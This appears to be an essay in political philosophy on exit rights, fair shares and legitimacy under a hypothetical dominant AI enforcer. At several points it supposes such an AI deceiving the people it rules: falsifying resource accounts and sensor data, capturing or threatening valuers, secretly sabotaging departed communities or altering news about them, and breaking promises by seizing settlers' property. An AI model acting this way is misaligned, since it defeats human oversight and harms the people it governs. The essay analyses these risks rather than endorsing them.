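People who say "you could have left" may mean that the person who stayed has an obligation to obey, or only that she has less to complain about. Suppose an enforcer imposes a nightly curfew and a resident ignores it. If staying was consent, she has broken an agreement, and the enforcer may hold her to it. If the open border only makes the enforcer's rule less objectionable, she has broken no agreement, and the enforcer has to defend the curfew in some other way, such as by showing that it prevents murders. Her complaint is still weaker than a prisoner's, because she could have left.

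Simmons helps to explain why people confuse these. He distinguishes acts that are signs of consent from acts that merely "imply" it, such as accepting police protection. A person who accepts the benefits of government may owe something in return out of fairness or gratitude, not because she agreed to anything. She might owe just as much if nobody were allowed to leave.

The claim about obligation holds only if the person who stays is an adult who knows what staying commits her to, has the means to leave and a place to go beyond the enforcer's reach, and has wishes that nobody has tampered with. Even then, the enforcer must already have some right to make her choose between obeying and leaving. The other claim requires less and can be true to a degree, since each improvement in the terms of exit makes the order a little less like a prison. It is also more plausible for any exit guarantee that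 an enforcer is likely to offer. But it doesn't excuse much, just as an employer who beats his workers cannot defend himself by pointing out that they were free to resign.

### Rulers whose reasons nobody can follow

Both claims assume that residents can judge what they are staying for. Tony Rost, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), asks what happens to legitimacy when they can't. He imagines a single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, with a limited constitutional role such as checking that states comply with a treaty. The system tries to do its job, and humans can overrule or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Even under these favourable assumptions, Rost finds that it fails John Rawls's standard of public reason, which requires rulers to justify their power by reasons that citizens can assess. Better tools may help if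 the system's reasoning is only opaque, but if it is incomprehensible, people could inspect every step and still not follow it.

This matters most when an AI system makes the rules as well as enforcing them, since a human government with an automated police force could still explain its own decisions. It doesn't rule out consent altogether, because patients consent to operations they barely understand. But patients can ask a second surgeon, while people under a single dominant AI system may have nowhere to get an independent opinion.

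A resident can still judge how her own life is going, and leave if it goes badly. This resembles the route to legitimacy that Rost considers most promising, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can check this from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost sees two obstacles. The enforcer may change the world so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it, and it may be able to shape the measures people use to judge it. Communities that leave would help with the first, because the people who stayed could see how others live without the enforcer. But the people who stayed would have to trust that it was not secretly making those communities fail or altering the news from them.

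Rost also applies Philip Pettit's stricter idea of freedom as non-domination. For Pettit, people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if he never uses it. An enforcer that can withdraw the exit guarantee at will still has that power over everyone who stays, and over anyone who has left but is still within its reach. By this standard, permission to leave makes the enforcer's rule less objectionable only if something prevents the enforcer from revoking that permission.

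## What share is owed to those who leave?

People who leave an AI-enforced order might claim anything from the cost of their journey out to an equal share of all its wealth. Philosophers of property rarely wrote about people leaving, but their theories imply answers, which depend heavily on how much of the order's wealth came from nature and how much people made.

Suppose a political order of 100 people holds natural resources worth 1,000, such as land and ore, and wealth that its members made worth 9,000, such as houses and machines. Ten members want to leave. Two of the ten are too disabled to work, and the other 98 members of the order contributed equally to the 9,000, about 92 each.

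The simplest rule gives each leaver what she made. The eight who worked take 92 each, so the group leaves with about 735. The two disabled leavers get nothing, and nobody gets any land, because nobody made it.

### Enough and as good

Locke's *Second Treatise* starts from something like this rule. Locke holds that people own themselves, and therefore their labour, and that they come to own a piece of unowned nature by working on it. He guesses that labour accounts for at least nine tenths of the value of useful things, and nine tenths is also its share in the example. But he adds a condition, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, that "enough, and as good" must be left for others. Taking a long drink from a river, for instance, injures nobody if the whole river is still there.

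If good land lies empty beyond the border, the proviso only requires the order to let the leavers go and settle it. If the enforcer has claimed all the land, it has not left enough and as good, and the ten can fairly ask for a tenth of the natural resources, worth 100. Locke saw little conflict because he thought the world had enough land for twice its people. He also counted inland America as vacant, although people lived there. An enforcer could make the same mistake about an island where other people fish, and wrongly conclude that it owes the leavers no resources.

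Locke suggests that people without land gain from enclosure too. Cultivated land yields at least ten times as much as the same land lying waste, so a man who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred has in effect given ninety to everyone else. Nozick develops this thought in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he points out that a strict proviso would forbid all ownership of land once land runs short. Whoever takes the last good plot leaves the next person without one, so taking it is wrong. But then the person before him left him no plot he could rightly take, so that taking was wrong too, and so on back to the first owner. Nozick's weaker version allows owners to leave others no land to claim, as long as those others are no worse off than they would be if nobody owned the land and everyone could use it.

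The eight workers leave with 92 each, surely more than they could have gathered from unowned land, so the order owes them nothing more under Nozick's proviso. It might owe the disabled leavers a little. Nozick sets no figure for life without ownership, but if it is worth 2, the order must bring each of them up to 2. But someone who can't work might not have survived in such a world, in which case the order owes them nothing.

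Nozick's version is more useful to leavers who need somewhere to go. He says nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for a drink. An enforcer that has claimed every habitable island is in much the same position, so even this undemanding standard would require it to let leavers live on one.

### Owning oneself and sharing the earth

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick about self-ownership but think he lets the first owners of natural resources keep too much. According to *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice*, self-ownership means that people owe others service only because of their own voluntary acts, such as making a promise or wronging someone. A state may not force a surgeon to operate, for example. But nobody made the land under her hospital. Left-libertarians infer that nobody starts with a better claim to it than anyone else, so people who take more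 than their share should pay the others. Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, thinks this combination can respect liberty and security as well as equality and prosperity.

The inference is open to dispute. In a 2013 debate with Vallentyne in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, the libertarian Jan Narveson argues that even if free people may all use the earth, it doesn't follow that each is entitled to an equal share, or to any share. Vallentyne thinks this is false, but he accepts that self-ownership is compatible with both very equal and very unequal property rights, and says the hard part is justifying one set over another. An enforcer could therefore respect self-ownership and consistently refuse leavers a share of nature. To claim a share, leavers need a separate argument that nature belongs to everyone equally. They can start from the fact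 that no one made nature, but this shows only that the first owners had no special claim to it, and they would still have to show that everyone has an equal claim.

Hillel Steiner gives the plainest version of the equal claim in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), arguing that each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. In the example, each person gets 10, disabled or not, on top of whatever they have made, so the ten leave with 835.

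Vallentyne (2000), in *Left-libertarianism*, counts Thomas Paine among the early writers who held such a view. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine argued that a farmer owns his improvements but not the earth, so he owes everybody else a ground rent. Paine wanted a national fund to pay each person fifteen pounds at twenty-one and ten pounds a year from the age of fifty, with the same pension for younger people who were blind or lame. Most of the money would come from an inheritance tax, set at a tenth for direct heirs. If the whole 10,000 in the example passed to direct heirs once in a generation, the tax would raise 1,000, or 10 per person, which happens to match Steiner's figure. However, the fund would pay most people only at certain ages, so a woman who left at thirty, having spent her fifteen pounds, would have nothing from the fund to take with her. She would get a pension later only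 if the order sent it abroad.

### Equal chances to live well

Steiner's 10 is worth less to someone who needs a wheelchair and a carer. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*, objects to equal resources because disabilities change how much people can get out of the same goods. He proposes equal opportunity for welfare instead, so that those who end up badly off through risks they chose have no claim to more. Otsuka, in *Self-Ownership and Equality*, builds this standard into the Lockean proviso, so that people may take natural resources only in shares consistent with everyone having an equal opportunity to live well.

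Suppose the two disabled leavers each need three times as much as others to live equally well. They then count as six people, which brings the count for the whole order to 104, and an equal chance for all requires about 96 for each able person and 288 for each disabled one. The able people already have 92 each from their work, so they take about 4 each from nature, and the disabled leavers take the rest. The ten leavers go with 1,346 in total.

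Someone has to decide that the multiplier is three rather than two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets aside theories that compare one person's wellbeing with another's, because it says liberals have no basis for such comparisons. That seems too strict, since the order could hardly plan a hospital without comparing people's wellbeing. But an enforcer biased against the leavers could choose a low multiplier and claim to be following Otsuka's principle. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes another reason to compensate disabled people, which is that they lack a resource other people have. This approach avoids measuring anyone's happiness, though someone still has to put a price on the missing ability.

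The example also bears on a complaint about left-libertarianism in general. Barbara Fried's *Left-Libertarianism* describes it as an attempt to use libertarian premises to support the politics of the egalitarian left, and questions whether it differs from existing egalitarian theories. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka's *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* replies that it does. At first sight the figures support Fried, because the ten would also leave with 1,346 if nobody owned the fruits of their labour and the order divided all 10,000 according to need.

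Self-ownership makes a difference only when natural resources are too scarce to make everyone equally well off. If the resources were worth 500, the two disabled people could have at most 250 each. They would live less well than the others, and the order could not tax the others' 92 to make up the difference. Otsuka claims only that self-ownership and equality are compatible across a wide range of circumstances, and this case falls outside that range.

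| Principle | Each able leaver | Each disabled leaver | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 92 | 0 | 735 |
| Locke, with good land free elsewhere | 92 | 0 | 735 |
| Locke, with all land claimed | 102 | 10 | 835 |
| Nozick | 92 | 2 at most | 739 at most |
| Steiner | 102 | 10 | 835 |
| Paine | About 102, partly as a later pension | More than 10 | About 835 |
| Otsuka | 96 | 288 | 1,346 |

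The eight able leavers have little reason to care which principle is adopted, since the choice changes their shares by about a tenth, but a disabled leaver might get anything from nothing to 288 depending on the principle.

### When machines make the wealth

Each able leaver does fairly well in the table because she made 92 herself. In an AI-enforced order, AI systems owned by the enforcer might make nearly all of the 9,000. Payment by contribution would then give the ten leavers nothing, while Steiner's principle would give them 100 in total and Otsuka's roughly 135.

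The enforcer would say it made this wealth. *Left-libertarianism* defines natural resources as those that did not result from anyone's choices, a definition that excludes AI systems but not the ore and energy that go into them. The enforcer could also cite Locke, who says that the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut are his. If an AI system is more like the horse, its owner keeps what it produces. If it is a person, Locke's argument suggests that it owns itself and its work, so the leavers have no better claim to its products than the enforcer does.

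Leavers can also cite Locke, who says that the labour in a loaf of bread includes the work of those who broke the oxen, dug the iron for the plough and felled the timber. An AI system likewise depends on the work of the millions of people, living and dead, whose writing it learned from. But Locke was showing how little nature contributes, and he didn't suggest that the man who broke the oxen could claim a share of every loaf, since presumably somebody had paid him. The argument is stronger for writers whom nobody paid. But no one could work out what each of them added, so the argument supports an equal dividend for everyone better than individual payments.

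A third view treats the wealth as inherited. Steiner thinks the dead have no property rights, so what they owned returns to the common stock. Otsuka reaches a similar result by allowing people only a lifetime lease on natural resources and on any improvements they make to them. The Mises Review, which is hostile to Otsuka, complains that little remains of self-ownership if a man cannot pass on even the product of his own labour to his children. If everyone who made the 9,000 is dead, Steiner's principle gives the ten leavers 1,000 and Otsuka's gives them 1,346 again.

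For these ten people, who owns the AI-made wealth therefore matters much more than whether Steiner or Otsuka is right about nature. An order that lasted for centuries would gradually hold more wealth whose makers had died, which ought to help leavers. But an AI system or a permanent institution could hold a lifetime lease on that wealth indefinitely, so Otsuka's rule would need a fixed term of years to have any effect on such an enforcer.

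### People born later and people copied

All the equal shares depend on how many people there are. If the ten leavers take natural resources worth 100 and have thirty children, the forty of them hold 2.5 each, while the ninety who stayed hold 10 each. The children can say that they never agreed to the division. They could cite Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter quoted in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after nineteen years.

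Dividing the resources again in each generation would be fairer to the children, but the community that left would have to keep dealing with the enforcer indefinitely. If the leavers had fewer children than the people who stayed, they would have to give land back, so the enforcer would have a standing reason to count their population and survey their fields. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave them alone. A single payment at departure is less fair to later generations, but it allows the two sides to end their dealings.

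Digital minds make the problem much worse because they can be copied. Suppose the enforcer creates 900 digital citizens, each with an equal claim on nature. Each share falls from 10 to 1, and the ten leavers' combined share falls from 100 to 10. If the leavers were digital, they could instead make 990 copies of themselves before leaving and claim about 917 of the 1,000.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, find the same weakness in a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have as strong a claim as humans, an equal payment must fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount that keeps a digital mind running. Otsuka's principle slows this fall because it gives smaller shares to minds that need less. If each of the enforcer's 900 copies needed a hundredth of what a person needs, together they would count as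 nine people, but the enforcer could make 90,000 copies and they would count as 900 again.

One remedy is to base shares on the population on the day the enforcer made the promise, so that no group could claim more by growing faster. Forethought proposes something similar for a coalition of countries that builds AGI together. Each country would have a fixed voting weight, because under one person, one vote, whichever country grew its population fastest could seize power. Forethought admits that these weights might become very disproportionate over time. Fixed exit shares would have the same fault, since everyone born after the promise would have to live off someone else's share.

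Shulman and Bostrom suggest placing the burden on whoever creates the new mind. A creator could have to post a bond large enough to meet the mind's needs, or a person who copied herself could have to share her vote with the copies. If the second rule applied to exit shares, the leavers' 990 copies and their originals would split ten people's shares. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits on digital minds need not be discrimination, because they think societies would also restrict human births if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Sharing seems fair to someone who chose to copy herself. It is harsher on a mind that someone else created to dilute other people's shares. A bond would protect that mind better because its creator would have to provide for it.

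### Who gets space

In the example, somebody already holds all the natural resources, but in reality most of them lie unclaimed in space. *How to Make the Future Better*, by William MacAskill, notes that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. MacAskill worries that the rule will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab these resources holds them indefinitely and could then outgrow everyone else without a war. He would like governments to delay large claims, or to require international agreement before anyone makes them. He raises the idea of equal division without endorsing it, and asks whether it would have to include future generations, the dead and digital people.

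Goldstein and Salib think first seizure matters much less, because people trade. Rockefeller and Carnegie took enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Resources tend to move to whoever can use them best, and an owner who hoards them encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up. Goldstein and Salib also think that people have less reason to put a resource to good use under collective ownership, and that if everyone owns a sliver of it, any one of them can hold up a project by refusing to sell. They prefer clear property rights in medium-sized bundles, even if the first to arrive gets them.

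Goldstein and Salib's point about costs is a good objection to dividing an asteroid into eight billion plots, or to requiring everybody's consent before anyone may mine it. *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income*, which is sympathetic to equal claims on nature, also rejects the consent requirement as implausible. But Steiner's principle divides the value of natural resources, not the resources themselves. An authority could auction whole asteroids and pay each person an equal share of the proceeds, and the buyers would still have the clear titles that Goldstein and Salib want.

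The argument from trade is weaker for leavers, because trade moves resources to people who can pay for them, and leavers without a share have nothing to pay with. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that when bargaining becomes very cheap, the question of allocation is largely "who starts with what". They rely on taxes and transfers to correct inequality, but people who have left an order can't vote for its taxes and may not qualify for its payments. Standard Oil had a government above it that could break it up, but a dominant enforcer would not, and it might refuse to sell at any price to people who could become rivals. Goldstein and Salib may well be right that early claims will matter less with time where several powers compete, but under a single enforcer, leavers would need their share before they could benefit from trade.

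Space may hold so many resources that the enforcer could give every leaver a generous minimum and lose very little. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) tentatively suggests that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe and, with less confidence, that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10%. For eight billion people, the quadrillionths would add up to less than a thousandth of one per cent. An enforcer that held the rest could grant this minimum without first deciding between Steiner and Otsuka. But the ten leavers would still need tools, food and somewhere to live within reach, which a claim to a distant star would not provide.

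## Who decides what the share is worth?

Suppose the ten leavers and the enforcer agree on Steiner's principle, so the enforcer owes them a tenth of the value of the order's natural resources, or 100 out of 1,000. But the enforcer also owns the mines and keeps the accounts. If it reports that several mines are nearly exhausted and that the total is only 600, it can pay 60 and claim to have kept its promise. The leavers could prove otherwise only by inspecting the mines, and they would need the enforcer's permission to do that.

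### Dividing without a valuer

Mathematicians have worked out ways to divide property fairly without anybody assessing it. In the oldest, *divide and choose*, one party splits the property into two parts she considers equal, and the other picks one. Abraham does something like this in Genesis when his herdsmen quarrel with Lot's over pasture. He lets Lot choose which way to go, then goes the other way. Even if the parties disagree about what the property is worth, the divider always gets half by her own valuation, and the chooser gets at least half by his, because two parts cannot both be worth less than half.

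The *moving knife* works for any number of people, *n*. Somebody passes a knife slowly across a cake from left to right. As soon as anyone thinks the slice to the left of the knife is worth 1/*n* of the cake, she calls out, takes the slice and drops out. The knife moves on until only one person remains, and she takes what is left. Everyone who called out has 1/*n* by her own valuation. The last person never called, so she thinks each of the other slices is worth at most 1/*n*, which leaves at least 1/*n* for her. People may still envy each other. With three people, the first to call may think one of the others got half the cake.

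Leavers who are entitled to a tenth of the property can use a version of divide and choose. The enforcer sorts the property into ten lots that it considers equal, and the leavers pick one. At least one lot must be worth a tenth or more to them, and the enforcer keeps nine tenths by its own valuation. The enforcer no longer gains by lying about the mines, because if it pretends they are nearly worthless and puts them all in one lot, the leavers can take that lot.

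All this assumes that both sides know who is entitled to what, that the property can be divided, and that somebody will enforce the result. An enforcer could exploit each assumption. It could leave its best mine off the list before the property is sorted into lots. If a power station is worth more than everything else together, the property can't be split into ten equal lots, so the enforcer could offer money instead, and somebody would have to value the power station after all. The enforcer could also take back the chosen lot a week later, and the leavers would have no one to appeal to.

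The phrase "by her own valuation" has a further weakness, because people value things by what they know about them. Suppose one lot contains a good-looking reactor that only the enforcer knows will fail within two years. The leavers choose that lot and go, believing that they got more than a tenth. They would do no better if they divided the goods into lots and the enforcer chose nine, since it would leave them the worst one. Drawing a lot at random would protect them better. Even if the enforcer made the lots unequal, the leavers would be equally likely to get any of them, so they would get a tenth on average even if they knew nothing about reactors. However, they might be unlucky, and they would need a lottery that the enforcer couldn't rig.

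An enforcer that has watched people all their lives can also exploit what it knows of their tastes. Suppose it must divide some farmland and a harbour equally with a group that values the farmland at 80 and the harbour at 20, while the enforcer values each at 50. It offers the group slightly more than five eighths of the farmland, which is just over half the total value by the group's estimate. It keeps the harbour and the rest of the farmland, which together are worth nearly 69 to it. The group has no grounds for complaint under the rules, but the enforcer has taken almost all the gain made possible by their different valuations.

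### How states have divided their property

When countries have broken up, governments have mostly bargained over how to divide the property. The nearest thing to a general rule is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives and Debts* (1983). When part of a state separates, the new state gets the state-owned land and buildings in its territory, along with movable property connected to the old state's work there, which might include the local fire engines. It also gets an "equitable proportion" of other movable property, such as a gold reserve. The treaty contains no formula for calculating this proportion, and the two sides may agree on a different division.

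These rules would suit a town that seceded from an AI-enforced state and stayed where it was. The town would get its public buildings and power station, normally without paying for them. People who left for an empty island would get none of the buildings and would have to argue over their equitable proportion of the rest. The treaty also covers only separations that conform to international law, so an enforcer could call the departure illegal and deny that the treaty applied.

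The conference adopted the text by 54 votes to 11, with 11 abstentions. *United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983) lists the United States, Britain, France and West Germany among the opponents. The treaty needed fifteen states to bring it into force but had only seven by August 2009, according to Aust's introductory note to it, *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives and Debts*. Aust, a former legal adviser to the British diplomatic service, thinks that relying on equity made the treaty too vague to apply to particular cases. The Institut de Droit International, a body of international lawyers, still sought to reaffirm general rules in *State Succession in Matters of Property and Debts* (2001), a resolution that followed the break-ups of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia.

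A vague rule can be enough when both sides want to settle, as the breakup of Czechoslovakia shows. According to Aust, the Czech Republic and Slovakia favoured dividing the federal property roughly 2 to 1, in proportion to their populations, a solution inspired by the treaty's equitable principles.

The Yugoslav republics took far longer. The government in Belgrade claimed to be the old Yugoslavia under a new name, not one of several successor states. The treaty also gave the parties room to delay. It defines state property as whatever the old state owned under its own law, but Yugoslavia's constitution had put property in "social ownership", meaning it belonged to society as a whole rather than to the state. The republics signed an agreement in 2001, after Slobodan Milošević's fall. It has fifty pages of annexes and doesn't mention the treaty. Aust says that equity was of little practical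 help in the negotiations and that the republics mostly resorted to "old-fashioned horse-trading".

An enforcer would resemble Belgrade more than Prague, because it would still exist after the leavers had gone and would already hold the property. It could also copy Belgrade's constitutional argument by transferring all its property to a foundation run by its AI systems and then reporting that the state owned nothing. The other Yugoslav republics had their own governments and territory during the years they spent arguing, but ten people waiting at a dock could not hold out that long.

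### The date of the valuation

Under the 1983 treaty, property normally changes hands on the date when the new state replaces the old one, and the old state must prevent damage to it until then. Each Yugoslav republic had a different date, and Aust notes that all of them were hard to determine exactly. If AI were expanding the economy rapidly, a dispute over the date could affect the share's value more than a dispute over principles.

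Suppose the common property is worth 100 when the order begins and grows by 30% a year. After ten years it is worth 100 × 1.3¹⁰, or about 1,379. A group that leaves then with a right to a tenth gets 10 if the guarantee uses the founding value and about 138 if it uses the value at departure.

The leavers' tenth was in the pool all along, growing with everything else, so they should get more than the original 10, even if the enforcer says its machines produced the growth. If it paid them only 10, it would in effect have borrowed their property for ten years without interest. The enforcer has a better case for withholding the growth from people who arrived in the ninth year, or where the growth came from the work of members who are staying.

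The enforcer can still abuse a share fixed at departure. If it knows the date in advance, it can wait until the next day to open a new mine. Averaging the value over several years would make this less profitable, but in a growing economy the average is always below the current value. In the example, the average over the last five years is only 873, so leavers would lose more than a third of their share. They can lose even more if payment is slow. If the enforcer correctly assesses the share at 138 but takes three years to pay and adds no interest, the pool will have grown to about 3,030, and the leavers will receive less than 5% of it.

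Leavers could avoid choosing a date by keeping a tenth of the pool as a permanent stake and collecting its income. But this would tie them to the enforcer, as would dividing the pool again in each generation.

### Capturing the valuer

The obvious remedy is an independent valuer. A valuer is *captured* when the party it is supposed to check gains control of its decisions, and a dominant enforcer would have unusual means of doing this. It could bribe a human valuer who lived under its rule, or threaten her or her children, openly or by implication. An AI valuer might have learned from data that the enforcer selected. Even an honest valuer would reach the wrong figure if the enforcer gave her false accounts, so controlling the mine's sensors may be enough to distort the valuation.

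Businesses that must agree on a price have ways to make it harder for one side to capture the valuation. Each side can appoint a valuer, and those two can appoint a third. The sides can also require the panel to pick one of their figures instead of splitting the difference, which discourages exaggeration. If the share is really worth 95 and the leavers ask for 100, an enforcer that offers 60 will probably lose, so it would do better to offer 92. This works only if the panel can tell that the share is worth about 95. Valuers from a rival power would be the hardest to intimidate, but if a single institution dominates, no rival exists to send them.

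Another approach is to let leavers reject the valuation. The enforcer would name a cash price for a tenth of the property, and the leavers could take either the cash or a randomly drawn lot. If the price was too low, they would take the lot. Their threat to take the lot is credible only if the property can be divided and people could live on what they drew. Otherwise they would accept almost any offer, since a family can't live on, for example, a quarter of a steelworks.

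The guarantee could also specify goods instead of a value, such as a certain generating capacity, a year's food and a set of tools for each person. The leavers could count these at the dock without relying on the enforcer's claims about its mines. But a fixed list would go out of date, and after fifty years of rapid technological change it might entitle them only to obsolete equipment. It would also give them no share of any growth. Still, a small group with no friends outside may be better off with a list it can check than with a larger share whose value it can't verify.

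### What kibbutz members left behind

An enforcer that decides what the exit share is worth can keep people in by setting the value low. The best evidence on how forfeited property affects who leaves comes from Israel's kibbutzim, communities that traditionally held all property in common and shared income equally. Members could leave at any time, but they took only their skills and a modest sum.

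Ran Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* (2007 draft, published 2008) treats the kibbutz as a kind of insurance. People join before they know how much they will be able to earn. Once they find out, the high earners have a reason to leave. Suppose half the members could earn 100 outside and half could earn 40, so that equal sharing gives everyone 70. If the kibbutz also owns property worth 40 per member, which leavers forfeit, everyone who stays has 110 and the high earners remain. If the property is worth only 10 per member, staying gives the high earners 80, so they leave for 100. Each remaining member then has 60, made up of 40 in earnings, their own 10 of property and the 10 that a leaver gave up.

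Abramitzky used a financial crisis to test this. Until the 1980s the kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts and had similar living standards. Many had borrowed heavily while high inflation made loans easy to repay, and the government's 1985 programme to stop inflation left some with enormous debts. New regulation then ended the mutual guarantees, so each kibbutz had to live on its own wealth. Abramitzky argues that how much a kibbutz lost depended largely on luck and timing. The data cover 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total.

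While all kibbutzim still shared income equally, the richer ones lost fewer members. Each extra point of credit rating went with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after adjustment for factors such as kibbutz size and members' ages. Richer kibbutzim were also more likely to keep equal sharing later, with an increase of one standard deviation in wealth raising the chance from about 14% to 26%. Wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in equality and socialist ideology alone explained 6%, so most of the variation had other causes.

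Abramitzky also followed individual kibbutz members from the 1983 census to the 1995 census. Of the 1,577 members in the sample, 343 left in that period (Abramitzky 2011, *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*). Finishing high school raised the chance of leaving by nearly ten percentage points, and people in highly skilled occupations were also more likely to leave. Skilled people often move from the country to the city anyway, but those who left kibbutzim were more skilled than migrants from other rural areas (Abramitzky 2009, *The effect of redistribution on migration*).

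There is good but indirect evidence that members stayed because they could not take their full share of the property with them. Israel's statistics bureau withheld the names of the individuals' kibbutzim, so Abramitzky could not check whether a kibbutz's wealth especially discouraged its most productive members from leaving. There was also no group of kibbutzim that paid leavers a full share and could serve as a comparison. Members of a rich kibbutz may have stayed partly for its better housing and swimming pool, and might have stayed for these even if they could have taken their share. Bad management could also have caused a kibbutz to lose both money and members. *The Limits of the Commune* (Nye 2020), a review of Abramitzky's later book, attributes the kibbutzim's early success to ideological commitment and the special circumstances of Israel's founding, along with well-designed rules,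 so the exact figures are unlikely to hold elsewhere.

Limits on education, as well as on property, made it hard to leave a kibbutz. For many years the kibbutzim did not allow members to go to college. By the 1970s they permitted subjects that were useful to the kibbutz, such as agronomy, but not law, which members could have practised anywhere. An enforcer that had to pay an honest exit share could still make leaving hard by teaching people only what was useful inside its borders.

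### A share that is too large

In Abramitzky's model, a full exit share would stop property from giving people a reason to stay. A high earner in the richer kibbutz, where the property is worth 40 each, stays because she has 110 inside and would have only 100 outside. If she could take her 40 with her, she would have 140 outside and would leave. She would stay only if leavers could take no more than a quarter of their part, or 10. If the property were worth 120 each, the kibbutz could let leavers take three quarters and still keep her. A rich order can therefore let leavers take a larger fraction than a poor one can, even if it depends on its most productive members.

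A large share may also attract people who intend to collect it and leave. The kibbutzim faced a milder version of this problem, because equal sharing appeals most to people who earn little. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, an earlier version of Abramitzky's study, found that newcomers had earned less before joining than people who didn't join. Individual applicants had to live in a kibbutz for a year or two before the members voted on whether to admit them. An exit guarantee could similarly make the share grow with years of residence, though a person who needed to escape soon after arriving would then get the least.

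The worst danger is a run, in which people leave because they expect others to. Suppose 100 people together own property worth 1,000, and the guarantee lets each of them take 10. Movable goods make up 400. The other 600 is a power station and a harbour, which would be worth only 300 if just sixty people stayed to run them. The first forty people to leave take all the movable goods, and the sixty who stay are left with 5 each. Anyone who expects forty people to leave therefore has a reason to try to be one of them, even if she likes living there.

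The order could prevent this by paying leavers only what the property would be worth if everyone left, which is 700 in total, or 7 each. If forty people take 7 each, the other sixty still have at least 7 each, so nobody gains by going first. But each leaver gives up 3 to protect the others, and the enforcer could also lie about the 700, because nobody can observe what a harbour would be worth if everyone abandoned it.

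Automation would reduce both dangers. If machines run the harbour, it keeps its value however few people remain, and the order loses little when its best engineers leave. An AI-enforced order could then pay full shares without collapsing, and an enforcer that cited the risk of a run to justify small ones would deserve suspicion. A departing community that depended on its members' work would be in a harder position, much like a kibbutz, and might want to give its own leavers nothing, as a Hutterite colony in Canada did in *Hofer v. Hofer*.

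## Why would a dominant power keep its promise?

Suppose the valuation was honest and two thousand settlers have reached their island with tools, a reactor and a year's food. They can't get back the homes and jobs they gave up, but the enforcer could recover everything it paid them by sending a few drones. Political scientists and economists call this a *commitment problem*. A promise would benefit both sides, but nobody believes it because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Even if the enforcer sincerely intends to leave the settlers alone, it may fail to persuade anyone to board the ship, because people can't tell from its intentions today what it will want in ten years.

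### What the enforcer gains by waiting

Suppose the enforcer can either seize the settlers' property for a one-time gain of *G* or leave them alone and get *b* from them in each later year, for example through trade. Seizure ends that income permanently. The enforcer prefers a benefit now to the same benefit later, so it multiplies next year's income by a discount factor *d*, which lies between 0 and 1, the following year's by *d*², and so on. Keeping the promise is therefore worth *bd* + *bd*² + *bd*³ + …, which adds up to *bd*/(1 − *d*). The enforcer keeps its promise only if this is at least *G*, which requires *d* to be at least *G*/(*G* + *b*).

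Suppose the settlers' property is worth 100. If they bring the enforcer 5 a year, its discount factor *d* must be at least 100/105, or about 0.952, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. If they bring it 1 a year, *d* must be at least 0.990, or a rate of 1%. An enforcer that could earn 3% elsewhere would leave the settlers alone in the first case and rob them in the second. If they bring it nothing, even an extremely patient enforcer will take the 100, because no value of *d* below 1 is high enough.

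These figures can change after the settlers leave. If their property grows to 400 while trade stays at 5, the required *d* rises to about 0.988, so prospering makes them less safe. An enforcer that expects to lose power soon has a lower *d*, because it may not be around to benefit from future trade. If it expects the settlement to become a rival, *b* may be negative, and then the more it cares about the future, the more reason it has to attack. The settlers could lower *G* if they were strong enough to inflict losses on an attacker.

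### How AI changes the yearly benefit

Rulers have usually had a positive *b* because they needed what people produced, and serfs who starved or ran away could not grow wheat. An enforcer whose machines farm, mine and fight needs much less from people. Goldstein and Salib discuss the nearest existing case, which political economists call a rentier state. A Gulf oil state owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs only a few citizens to extract it, so it has less need to care what the rest think.

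Goldstein and Salib deny that AI would turn a democracy into a state like this. Norway also has a huge natural resource, but its government remains responsive to its citizens because it needs their votes to stay in office and private firms to get the oil out. But people who had left an AI-enforced order would probably have no vote there, and an enforcer with automated oil rigs wouldn't need the firms.

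*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the best reason to think that *b* will stay above zero. Even if an AI system refines zinc better than people do, it may gain by leaving the zinc to them and using its computing power for something more valuable, such as designing nanomachines. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is also why a surgeon who types quickly still employs a typist.

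But the surgeon and the typist don't compete for the same food. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the effect on human wages reverses if AI labour is limited by resources that people also need to live. Imagine that the enforcer earns 3 a year from goods it buys from the island's farms, but could earn 8 from computers powered by solar panels on the same land. It would gain by trading with the settlers, but it would gain more by replacing their farms with solar panels.

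### Fight now or trust later

The political scientist James Fearon modelled a similar choice for ethnic minorities in new states. A new state's army is often weak, so a minority that fights for secession straight away has some chance of winning. If it accepts the state instead, the majority builds up the army and police and then decides how to treat the minority.

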